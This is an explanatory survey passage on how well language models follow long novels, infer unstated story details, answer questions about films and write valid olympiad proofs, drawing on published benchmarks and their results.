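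Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that none of seven leading models, all released in early 2025, kept a stable understanding of a novel beyond 64,000 tokens. They tested the models on 40 old novels, ten in each of four length groups. The models had to summarize the plot with one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

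Writing out the correct answers would have taken a great deal of reading, so Hamilton and colleagues had each model do the tasks one chapter at a time and combined the results. They then gave the model the whole novel and measured how closely its new answer matched the combined one, from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the seven models. The last row gives the average similarity between answers paired at random.

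| Length of novel in tokens | Summary | Locations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 64,000–128,000 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Over 128,000 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Random pairs | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1's and Llama 4 Scout's summaries did not get worse on longer novels. But DeepSeek V3's summary score fell from 0.80 on novels of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens to 0.30 on the longest, and Gemma 3's fell to 0.16 on novels above 64,000 tokens. So for the strongest model, only the locations and, for the longest books, the time estimates support the claim of instability.

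Both of those tasks have problems. The location scores were poor even for the shortest novels, so length is not the main difficulty. A low score may not mean that the model failed to follow the story, because the score depends partly on how much two lists of characters overlap. A model might list 40 characters when working chapter by chapter, including a coachman who appears once, but name only the 12 main characters when asked about the whole novel. The lists would then overlap by less than a third even if all 12 locations were right.

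For the time estimates, Hamilton and colleagues added up the model's estimates of how long each chapter took. Suppose that a novel has three chapters that each cover one day, with ten years between the second and the third. The chapters add up to three days, so a model that read the whole book and correctly answered "ten years" would get a bad score because its answer didn't match the incorrect total from its own chapter estimates.

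The researchers' own control casts more doubt on this task. The models estimated time as well from the title and author alone as from the full text, so these estimates can't show how well a model reads. Location scores fell almost to zero without the text, as they should in a sound test. Summary scores fell by only about a third and stayed well above the level of random pairs. Hamilton and colleagues see limited evidence of memorization in this, but a model could also guess a good deal about a Victorian novel from its title. In another control, the researchers shuffled the chapters. This lowered summary and location scores when the models had to cover only the first part of the book, so the models were making some use of the order of events.

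The paper appeared at a workshop in March 2026 but still covered the same seven models from early 2025, so its limit of 64,000 tokens is a finding about those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released a few months later, was not among them. In tests by Du and colleagues, it answered questions about far longer books without losing accuracy.

### The same story at several lengths

A long novel can be harder to follow than a short one simply because its plot is more complicated. Fiction.LiveBench separates length from plot by using several versions of the same story. Epoch AI describes it as having 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site where people share their writing. To answer them, a model has to track the order of events and what each character knows, and draw conclusions that the text only hints at. The versions of each story range from almost the shortest possible text to the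 original, and all of them keep the details that matter for the question. If a model answers correctly from the short version and wrongly from the original, the added text must have caused the error.

With only 36 questions, small differences between models mean little. One question is worth 2.8 percentage points. For a model that would get 90% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 36), or 5 points, so two models with scores of 86% and 94% could be equally good. The stories are also on a public website, so models trained after they appeared may have had them in their training data, which could inflate their leaderboard scores.

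*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Lee, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAMLET, a test that sorts the key information in a book into three levels, from broad outline to fine detail. In an invented example, the top level might be that two families fight over a farm, the middle level that the younger son sells his share, and the lowest level that he signs the papers in a blacksmith's shop. The model writes a summary in response to a particular question, and an automatic grader checks how much of the information at each level the summary reproduces correctly. The grader agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. Models did worst at the lowest level, and they did worse on questions that called for analysis than on questions about what happened.

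This helps explain why the scores in the other tests seem to conflict. A model can write a respectable summary of a long novel, as GPT-4.1 did, and still get a specific claim about the same book wrong. A good summary would not be enough for Marcus's task, because someone who asks about a character's motives may well be asking about one scene.

### Results from 2026

More recent models have little trouble with a single chapter. *Narrative World Model* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 176 questions about long works of fiction, each with the chapter that contained its answer. Claude got all of them right and Gemini missed one. Claude had served as a judge in building the test, which might have favoured it, but that can't explain Gemini's score.

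The same two models did far worse when a standard search program chose passages for them based on similarity to the question, and both answered only 17.6% correctly. With the researchers' own system, which records the story's characters and events as it goes along, Claude reached 89.8% and Gemini 84.1%. The models could answer once they had the right evidence, so nearly all the errors came from the programs' failure to find it. Neither model read a whole book, so the test doesn't show whether they could have found the evidence themselves.

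*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot mistakes in a summary when they have the full text. The texts are in Chinese and English, at four lengths from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 test summaries contain serious errors, such as a wrong cause or events in the wrong order. The researchers tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that the task was still challenging. But a summary with only minor slips counts as sound, so a model has to judge how serious a mistake is as well as notice it, and could lose points for being too strict.

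Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the existing tests leave out much of what a novel contains. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) cites a survey of 78 benchmarks, which found that the benchmarks capture only 27% of narrative tasks well. They barely covered style, point of view or how an author reveals information, so a model could get a perfect score on most of them without noticing when a novel's narrator is lying.

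## Why do models lose track of long stories?

Models lose track of long stories mainly because they fail to find the right passages among a lot of other text. In a 2025 test, models combined four facts from a novel almost perfectly when given only the relevant paragraphs, but did much worse when those paragraphs were scattered through a long excerpt. Models from 2023 were especially bad at using information from the middle of a long text. The strongest models of 2026 have almost overcome this weakness on simple tests, but it returns when the surrounding text resembles what the model has to find.

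### How a model draws on earlier text

Suppose that Anna hides a letter in a clock in chapter 2 of a novel, and that chapter 30 contains the words "Anna opened the clock and took out the". To give "letter" a high probability, a model has to draw on chapter 2. Transformers do this with a calculation known as attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what the token needs from earlier text), a key (what the token can be matched on) and a value (the information it passes on). The calculation for the final "the" has three steps:

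1. Multiply the query of "the" by the key of each earlier token, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives each earlier token a score.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens.
3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results. The model uses the sum to update its representation of "the".

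The model repeats this in many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in each.

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes a little weight from the others. Suppose "letter" scores 8 points higher than every other token, and the others are tied. It gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 3% among 100,000. To get back to 75%, it would need a lead of about 13 points. A model therefore has to score relevant tokens further above irrelevant ones as a text gets longer.

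The computation required also rises steeply with the length of the text. The standard design compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, or half a million for 1,000 tokens and five billion for 100,000. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) say this is why developers often trained models on only 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time. Many newer models reduce the computation with sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

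### Why a long window can be hard to use

The scores described so far don't reflect the distance between two tokens. Many models add this information by rotating each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then also depends on the difference between the two angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens. Tokens at positions 880 and 900 have the same difference as tokens at positions 100,000 and 100,020. But a model trained on texts of 2,000 tokens has had no training on the difference for tokens 50,000 places apart. Developers can avoid this problem by spacing positions more closely, so that a longer text stays within the range of angles used in training. LongChat-13B's developers used this method to extend its window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, then trained the model further on texts of the new length.

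Long distances between tokens are rare even in long training texts. A text of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens that are d places apart, so the longest third of the distances accounts for only a ninth of the pairs. Most training texts are also much shorter than the window. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compared models trained with windows of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Both could use 1,280 tokens effectively once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training, so the number of times a distance occurred mattered more than the size of the window. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing research from 2024, reports that most open models could effectively use well under half of the length they were trained for.

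### Lost in the middle

Liu and colleagues tested whether the position of a fact matters. They paired each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google with a short Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They then put this passage at different places in a list with 9, 19 or 29 others that a search program had ranked as relevant but that did not contain the answer.

Models were most accurate when the relevant passage came first or last, and least accurate when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the best and worst positions. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with none. A version of the model with a context window four times as large did no better on the same inputs.

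One possible cause is that the question came after the text. A token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model processes the text before it reaches the question. Liu and colleagues tried putting the question both before and after the text. This solved the artificial task of looking up a random code in a list of 300, on which one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored as low as 45.6%, but it hardly changed the results with Wikipedia passages.

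*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the U-shape comes from the transformer's structure and exists before any training. The first tokens can influence every later token in every layer, so they reach the end of the text by many routes, while the last tokens have the most direct route. The tokens in the middle have neither advantage. In a small model, the dip in the middle became relatively deeper over the first 100 steps of training.

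Even if every transformer starts with this bias, later training can reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training on questions whose answers can lie anywhere in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The strongest recent models show little of the bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 20 passages. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points between positions, compared with 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A faint U-shape remained in most models, but it almost disappeared in DeepSeek's models when they wrote out their reasoning first. However, Li and colleagues chose the other passages at random, which makes the right one easier to spot than it was in the 2023 test.

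In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the surrounding text more confusing. They placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other material. When that material was solved problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 did about equally well in both positions, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 32 points lower at the greatest length when the problem was in the middle. When the material was unsolved problems, all four of these recent models lost between 16 and 56 points. With ordinary prose, three of the five older models tested lost almost nothing at any length.

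In the older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. These models had often solved the wrong problem, so at least part of the loss comes from confusion between similar items, not from position alone. Novels are full of similar items, and a model asked about one quarrel between two sisters may confuse it with any of a dozen others.

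### Length and the number of facts

A question about a novel can be hard because the book is long or because the answer depends on several facts. If a model finds and uses each fact correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get four facts right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied the two difficulties separately, using excerpts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from 83 old novels. GPT-4o wrote a question about one paragraph that mentioned an important character, place or object. It then rewrote the question so that the answer also needed a second, related paragraph, and so on up to four paragraphs. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for seven models, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

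| Text supplied | 1 paragraph needed | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed paragraphs | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |

When the models were given only the paragraphs needed to answer a question, their scores fell by one point as the number of those paragraphs rose from one to four. In the long excerpts, the same increase lowered scores by about 13 points. So these models could combine four facts, but often failed to find them all among tens of thousands of other words. In one type of error that Gupta and colleagues describe, the model lists only three of the four things asked for. Doubling the excerpt from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered scores by about five points, however many paragraphs the question needed.

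The errors were not independent. If they had been, a model that answered 81.7% of the one-paragraph questions correctly would have answered 45% of the four-paragraph ones correctly. It answered 68.9%. A model that can find one paragraph about a character can probably find others about the same character. Multiplying the success rates therefore exaggerates how fast accuracy falls, at least for questions built this way.

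Without the text, none of the models got more than 7% of the questions right, so they could not have answered from memory. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the average, still answering 78.6% of the hardest questions correctly.

### What happens inside the model

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared which parts of a novel people and models draw on when summarizing it. They collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels and had nine models summarize the same books. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes.

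The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models' summaries gave more weight to the ending. This bias was stronger when the models had the full text than when they had only the title and author, so it seems to come from processing the text rather than from what the models already knew about the book. But it was small on average. On a scale from 0 (the start of the book) to 1 (the end), the average sentence described a point at 0.54 in the human summaries and 0.57 in GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 also left out fewer chapters than people did (17% compared with 22%).

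For one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, Hicke and colleagues also measured how much attention weight each chapter got while the model wrote each sentence. Averaged over four novels, the sentence described the chapter with the most weight 63% of the time. Depending on the instructions, the figure was 86% or 95% for the short *Carmilla*, and 25% or 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters. Attention thus seems to spread to the wrong chapters in longer books, as one would expect when more text competes for weight. But a match is also less likely by chance when there are more chapters, and the measurement covers only the eight layers in which this model uses standard attention.

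Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that respond to stories. They used a second network to split the model's internal numbers into many features, each active on a certain kind of text. They picked the features whose activity rose with how strongly a passage showed characters who act, events in order and a vivid setting. These made up 0.6% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 0.1% in Llama 3.1 8B.

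Next, Liu, Joshi and colleagues switched these features off and compared the effect with switching off the same number of features at random. On a test of choosing the right ending for a four-sentence English story, Gemma's accuracy fell by 9.1 points more than with random features, and Llama's by 6.4. There was no such extra loss on science questions. When they switched off only the features most closely linked to characters who act, and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it wrote repair instructions instead.

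These models therefore contain something specific to stories that helps them choose an ending. But some of the features seem to respond to punctuation. The passages used to find them had a median length of 104 words, so the experiment can't show whether such features stop working properly over a whole novel.

### Searching, summarizing and taking notes

If the main problem is finding the right passages, a program can help by choosing what the model reads. In the simplest method, retrieval, the program cuts the book into pieces, converts each piece and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives the model only the pieces most similar to the question. When Gupta and colleagues gave models seven pieces of 350 tokens each, average accuracy was 49%, compared with 74% when the models had an excerpt of 128,000 tokens. Retrieval misses any passage that matters to the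 answer but doesn't resemble the question, and the model can't answer a question that needs four paragraphs if one is missing.

Summaries can supply the wider context that separate pieces of a book lack. A model can summarize each chapter, then summarize groups of those summaries, and repeat until it has a short outline of the whole book. This loses detail, because anything a chapter summary leaves out is missing from all the later ones.

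*Storyline Trees* combines an outline with search, so that the model can return to the original text:

1. A model divides each chapter into scenes and writes a title, a synopsis and a note on the significance of each one.
2. From these descriptions it writes a set of broad storylines, then divides them into narrower ones, down to four levels.
3. When a question arrives, the program retrieves the 20 most similar scenes and gives them to the model along with the outline.
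4. The model either answers or picks a storyline to look into. The title of that storyline becomes the next search, for up to ten rounds.

A variant builds the outline from the bottom up by grouping similar scenes and summarizing each group. The researchers also tested agents, here meaning models that work through a book in stages. MemAgent reads one part at a time and keeps updating a short set of notes. Tree of Agents has several copies of a model read different parts and exchange what they find. The table shows the percentage of NovelQA questions that two sizes of Qwen3 answered correctly in their own words.

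| Method | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text, cut off where the window ends | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| One search for 20 scenes | 49.8 | not reported |
| Repeated searches without an outline | 50.4 | not reported |
| MemAgent | 40.1 | 56.3 |
| Tree of Agents | 45.7 | 58.1 |
| Storyline tree, built from the bottom up | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Storyline tree, built from the top down | 51.5 | 60.3 |

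The storyline tree raised the larger model's score by 8.5 points compared with the plain text, but the smaller model's by only 2.7. Taking notes helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at selecting what to write down. MemAgent can't retrieve a detail that its notes omit.

The tree helped little on questions that need evidence from several places. The smaller model answered 30.5% of these correctly with the tree and 30.7% with Tree of Agents. The tree's advantage came from questions that need a single piece of evidence, on which it scored 66.3% and Tree of Agents scored 57.1%. The tree also did poorly on questions about how often something happens, which require checking the whole book instead of selected scenes. Building the tree takes at least one run of the model per chapter, which is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the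 same book.

These gains may not carry over to stronger models. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 84% when given an excerpt of 128,000 tokens and 56% when given pieces retrieved with the simplest kind of search.

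## Can models work out what a story leaves unsaid?

Models can make many of the inferences a story leaves to its readers, but in most published tests they do so less reliably than people, and they often reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The best model tested in early 2025 found plot holes in short stories as well as English students did. The gap between models and people is wider for novels and films, though almost no test covers the strongest models of late 2026.

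### Backstories that fit and backstories that don't

A reader who knows a character well can often tell whether an invented account of the character's youth fits the book, even if the book never describes that youth. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can do the same. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invented backstories for 40 characters from 13 novels, and four people who knew the books well labelled each of the 795 backstories as consistent with the novel or contradictory. The model being tested has to give each one the same label.

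Some items are easy. In one, Eustace Scrubb, from the *Narnia* books, is born in London, but in the text he is born in Cambridge. A harder one is an invented backstory for Faria, the learned old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. He joins the Jesuits, goes to Goa and secretly studies an ancient Indian medical text, which later makes him an expert on poisons. No single sentence in the novel rules this out. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. To agree with them, a reader has to recall what Faria says and does throughout the book and judge that a man with this past would have shown some sign of it.

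Such judgments can be debatable. In another item, Faria enters the University of Bologna at twelve and deciphers an alchemist's manuscript. The novel doesn't mention this either, but the annotators accepted it because it suits such a learned man.

Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. The figure matches the share left after removing the 94 items that a single detail contradicts (701 of 795), so it seems to include all 434 consistent items. A reader can't confirm from one passage that a backstory fits, because another passage might rule it out. Confirming it takes knowledge of the whole book, but not necessarily a long chain of reasoning.

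Three people who had not labelled the items judged 100 of them and got 82% right. Yu and colleagues mainly compare systems by F1, which they calculate for each of the two verdicts and then average:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the verdict "contradictory", P is the share of the model's "contradictory" verdicts that are right, and R is the share of contradictory items that the model identifies. People scored 81.7 and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.0, a gap of almost 17 points. The gap in plain accuracy is 13 points, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7% right.

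However, no model read a whole novel. The models worked from memory, from 40 retrieved passages totalling about 20,000 tokens, or, for OpenAI's Deep Research, from web searches. The passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Gemini did well on questions about whole novels when it had the full text, so the full text might have improved its score here too. Nobody seems to have published PRELUDE scores for 2026 models.

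The explanations were worse than the verdicts. People gave the right verdict for a sound reason on 79 of the 100 items, compared with 51 for Deep Research, 47 for DeepSeek-R1 and 43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than a third of Gemini's correct verdicts were based on faulty reasoning.

In one such case, Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, rescues Wu Anguo, a captain at Beihai, and receives a treatise on strategy as thanks. This contradicts the novel, which portrays both men as fighters with no gift for strategy. A model also rejected this account, but its reason was that Wu Anguo belonged at Hulao Pass, where he is maimed in battle. It missed that he was fighting there on behalf of Beihai.

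### Finding plot holes

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models notice when a story contradicts itself. They planted the contradictions in old short stories by the following steps (the blind miller is an invented example):

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes, such as that the miller is blind.
2. It rates how much each fact matters later. The program keeps only moderately important facts, because changing a trivial one would alter nothing and changing a central one would make nonsense of the story.
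3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the story as if the fact were false. The miller can now see, and he recognizes the thief by his red beard.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that a blind man recognizes a red beard.
5. A model checks that the changed lines really clash with the rest, and at least three people then check each story that passes.

The human checkers accepted about 70% of the stories. Sclar and colleagues mixed the 207 that remained with 207 unaltered ones. These stories average 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words, or roughly ten pages.

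The test has two scores. The first is the percentage of stories for which the model correctly says whether there is an error. For the second, a model that correctly reports an error must also quote at least one line that introduces the error and one line that the error contradicts. A program that always answers "no error" gets about half the marks on both.

| | Short: verdict | Short: verdict and lines | Longer: verdict | Longer: verdict and lines |
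|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as the students on the short stories. On the longer ones, its verdicts were only slightly better than those of a program that never reports an error, and it did worse than that program when it also had to quote the lines. Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3-mini's second score on the short stories fell from 52 at its lowest reasoning setting to 47 at its highest.

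The students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details, while the models often saw errors where there were none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, objected when a character tried on several suits after refusing to try any suit more than once. Without a human score for the longer stories, it is unclear how much of the decline on them is specific to models. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025.

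### Naming the culprit and citing the clues

In a 2023 interview, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used detective novels to explain why predicting words might require understanding. To predict the culprit's name on the last page, a model would have to make sense of the plot, the characters and the clues.

Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, asked three OpenAI models to name the culprit in old mystery stories. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 82.7%. But according to *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), the models got the full text, which in a classic mystery includes the scene where the detective explains everything. Gupta also thought the models had probably learned the culprits' names in training, so the study tested them with the characters' names changed. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only about 1 to 3%, according to *Watson & Holmes* (2026). The small drop doesn't prove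 that the models solved the mysteries, because the renamed stories still include the detective's explanation.

*DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by cutting each novel off before the answer appears. Annotators listed the steps of the detective's reasoning for each of the 1,200 multiple-choice questions, an average of 8.5 steps per question. One question, from an Agatha Christie novel, asks why Miss Sainsbury Seale disappeared. She took no luggage, so she probably didn't mean to leave. She had an appointment with a friend, and would normally have been back at her hotel by then. The detective infers that she is dead.

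Claude 3 Opus chose the right option 82% of the time, but its explanations contained only 37% of the steps. GPT-4's figures were 74% and 27%. Some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to mention. But GPT-4 got 43% of the answers right from the title and author alone, when guessing would give 25%, so a right answer didn't require following the clues.

Naming the culprit is weak evidence that a model has worked out the mystery, because there are few suspects. With six, a guess is right one time in six, and a model that has learned to distrust the most helpful guest may do better without following any clues. If the model must instead pick, from a list of 100 sentences, the three that give the culprit away, there are 161,700 possible choices, so a random guess will almost never be right. A good solution must also explain all the clues. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*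 (2025) contrasts the brilliant detective, who explains them all, with the gullible one, who builds a theory on a few clues taken at face value.

### Films

Marcus named films alongside novels, and a film adds the problem of seeing and hearing what happens. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, tested models on 61 popular films from 1963 or earlier. They watched the films and wrote 779 questions with four options each. One is about why a murderer doesn't leave the scene at once, and another is only about which character smokes. They then dropped 151 questions so that leading models given only a film's title and year would do no better than chance. The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash did on the rest.

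| What the model received | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 26.6 |
| 256 still pictures, no sound | 39.3 |
| Dialogue as text | 48.1 |
| Written descriptions of short clips, made with the sound on | 58.9 |
| Whole film with sound | 61.1 |

The model with the best score received both pictures and sound. Dialogue alone was more useful than silent pictures, although 256 pictures is only about one every 20 seconds in a 90-minute film.

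People correctly answered 82.0% of the questions about ten of the films. They answered them before Bamman and colleagues dropped some of the questions, so the comparison isn't exact. But even if people had got every dropped question right, they would have scored about 78% on the rest (assuming the ten films lost the usual share of questions), which is still higher than Gemini 3 Flash's score. The gap may be smaller for stronger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers used only to check what models remembered.

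*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) tests models on what the characters know and believe in 94 films released since 2023. One question is how Logan's trust in Wade changes in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises in minute 35 that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world, but admits in minute 61 that he isn't sure. In minute 112, Logan sees the agency decline to do so. The model has to answer in its own words, and another model checks which of the required points the answer contains.

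Given both pictures and subtitles, the open model Qwen3.6 did best, including 28% of the required points. It included 15% with subtitles alone and 9% with silent pictures. Even with the screenplay, which describes the action in words, the best model included only 51%, so trouble interpreting the pictures isn't the whole explanation for the low scores. That model contradicted about 10% of the points and left out far more. Shaar and colleagues tested only open models and give no human score. Their questions also came from a language model, and two human reviewers agreed on keeping both question and answer in only 77% of a sample.

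*NARU* (2026) tests models on very long Japanese videos and reports a separate score for questions about subtext, which is what speakers imply but don't say. Gemini 3 Flash answered 57.4% of the subtext questions correctly, compared with 76.2% of all the questions.

### Understanding or familiar plots?

Researchers disagree about what such scores mean. Sutskever believes that a model that predicts a story's outcome well enough must have understood the story. Yu and colleagues infer from the faulty explanations that models still "lack true comprehension" of the novels. Song, Yang and colleagues take a position in between in *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence* (2026). They argue that AI has largely mastered literal meaning but still has serious trouble with implied meaning.

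The sceptical explanation is that models have learned how plots usually go. Some test items allow this shortcut. In one *PRELUDE* item, a general in a realistic historical novel learns magic that makes his army march faster. A model could reject this plot from the genre alone.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". A test can't settle whether a model has some inner experience of a story, but it can show whether the model's answers depend on what happens in that particular story. Suppose a tester writes a new mystery in two versions that differ only in whether the gardener or the niece had the key to the study, which decides who is guilty. A model that relies on how such plots usually go would name the same person both times and get one version wrong, while a model that follows the clues would get both right. Given a third version that never mentions the key, the model should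 answer that nobody can tell. Answers that change with the evidence are more convincing than explanations, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way.

The plot-hole test comes closest to this design, since knowing how fairy tales usually go won't reveal a contradiction that someone has just planted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on short stories are therefore evidence that it kept track of the facts. Searching for pairs of clashing sentences would not have been enough, because a program that did this scored only 4% when it had to locate the errors. For novels, the best comparable evidence comes from *DetectiveQA*, where Claude 3 Opus scored 23% with only the title and author and 82% with the text. It must have used the text, but not necessarily the right clues. Nobody seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on paired versions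 of a whole novel.

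## Can models write valid proofs for competition problems?

The best models of 2026 can write complete, valid proofs for all six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. In spring 2025, most reasoning models scored below 5% when experts graded their proofs for a comparable American contest. Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the IMO that July, and two Chinese companies reported full marks a year later. Most of the companies have published little about how many attempts their systems made or how they chose which to submit.

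### A right answer and a valid proof

As with mystery novels, a model can get the right answer to a mathematical problem without a sound reason for it. Suppose the problem is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 2n so that none of them divides another. The most one can choose is one number from 1 to 2, two from 1 to 4 (3 and 4), and three from 1 to 6 (4, 5 and 6). A model could guess from this pattern that the maximum is always n, and be right without having proved it.

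Here is a plausible proof. The numbers from n + 1 to 2n are a valid choice, because twice any of them is more than 2n. We can't add a smaller number, because doubling it repeatedly eventually gives one of the chosen numbers, which it therefore divides. So n is the maximum.

Everything in this proof is true, but the last sentence doesn't follow. The argument shows that one particular choice can't be extended, but a different choice might be larger. For example, the number 1 on its own can't be extended either, since it divides everything, yet larger choices exist.

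A valid proof has to cover every possible choice of n + 1 numbers from 1 to 2n. Any whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (12 is 3 × 4, and 7 is 7 × 1). There are only n odd numbers between 1 and 2n, so two of the chosen numbers must have the same odd part, and the smaller of those two divides the larger. A test that checks only the answer would give the same mark to a correct guess, a faulty proof and a valid proof.

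### How the olympiad marks a proof

IMO contestants get three problems on each of two days and have four and a half hours each day. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), a jury of the national team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem before the contest. Afterwards, the contestant's team leaders and the host's graders, called coordinators, assess each solution independently. They then meet to agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to more senior coordinators and finally to the jury.

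A perfect score is 42. At most about half the contestants get medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so the gold cutoff depends on how hard the problems are. It was 29 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

Marking schemes give points for steps that a full solution needs. One problem in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n. For example, 11³ is 1331, whose digits in base 22 are 2, 16 and 11. Contestants had to prove that, for any given limit, every digit exceeds it when n is odd and large enough. Independent graders wrote a scheme that gave one point for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in a more manageable form, and two for showing that the digits must be large. The last point was for choosing a large enough n, and solutions that didn't prove that nᵏ has at most k digits lost it.

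### The proofs of early 2025

Early tests of mathematical ability mostly checked final answers, which a program can verify instantly. The best models already rivalled top students on contests of this kind. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote the scheme above for *Proof or Bluff?*, which tested whether models could also write proofs. They gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release, and had each model try each problem four times. Four experienced competitors graded the solutions, with two grading each one. The table shows average totals out of 42 for eight of the models, alongside the totals from two OpenAI models that graded the same solutions.

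| Model | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

Nearly all the points came from the two easiest problems. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks. Of the four best models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the other three may have been trained on solutions to them.

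Faulty logic was the most common error. Models often checked a special case and then claimed the general result, much as in the faulty proof about divisors. One problem gives a condition on a polynomial and asks for a proof that at least one of its roots is not a real number. Google's Flash-Thinking showed that the polynomial with roots 1 through n breaks the condition, and concluded that every polynomial with only real roots does too. Other models called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. In its failed proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited papers that Petrov and colleagues could not find.

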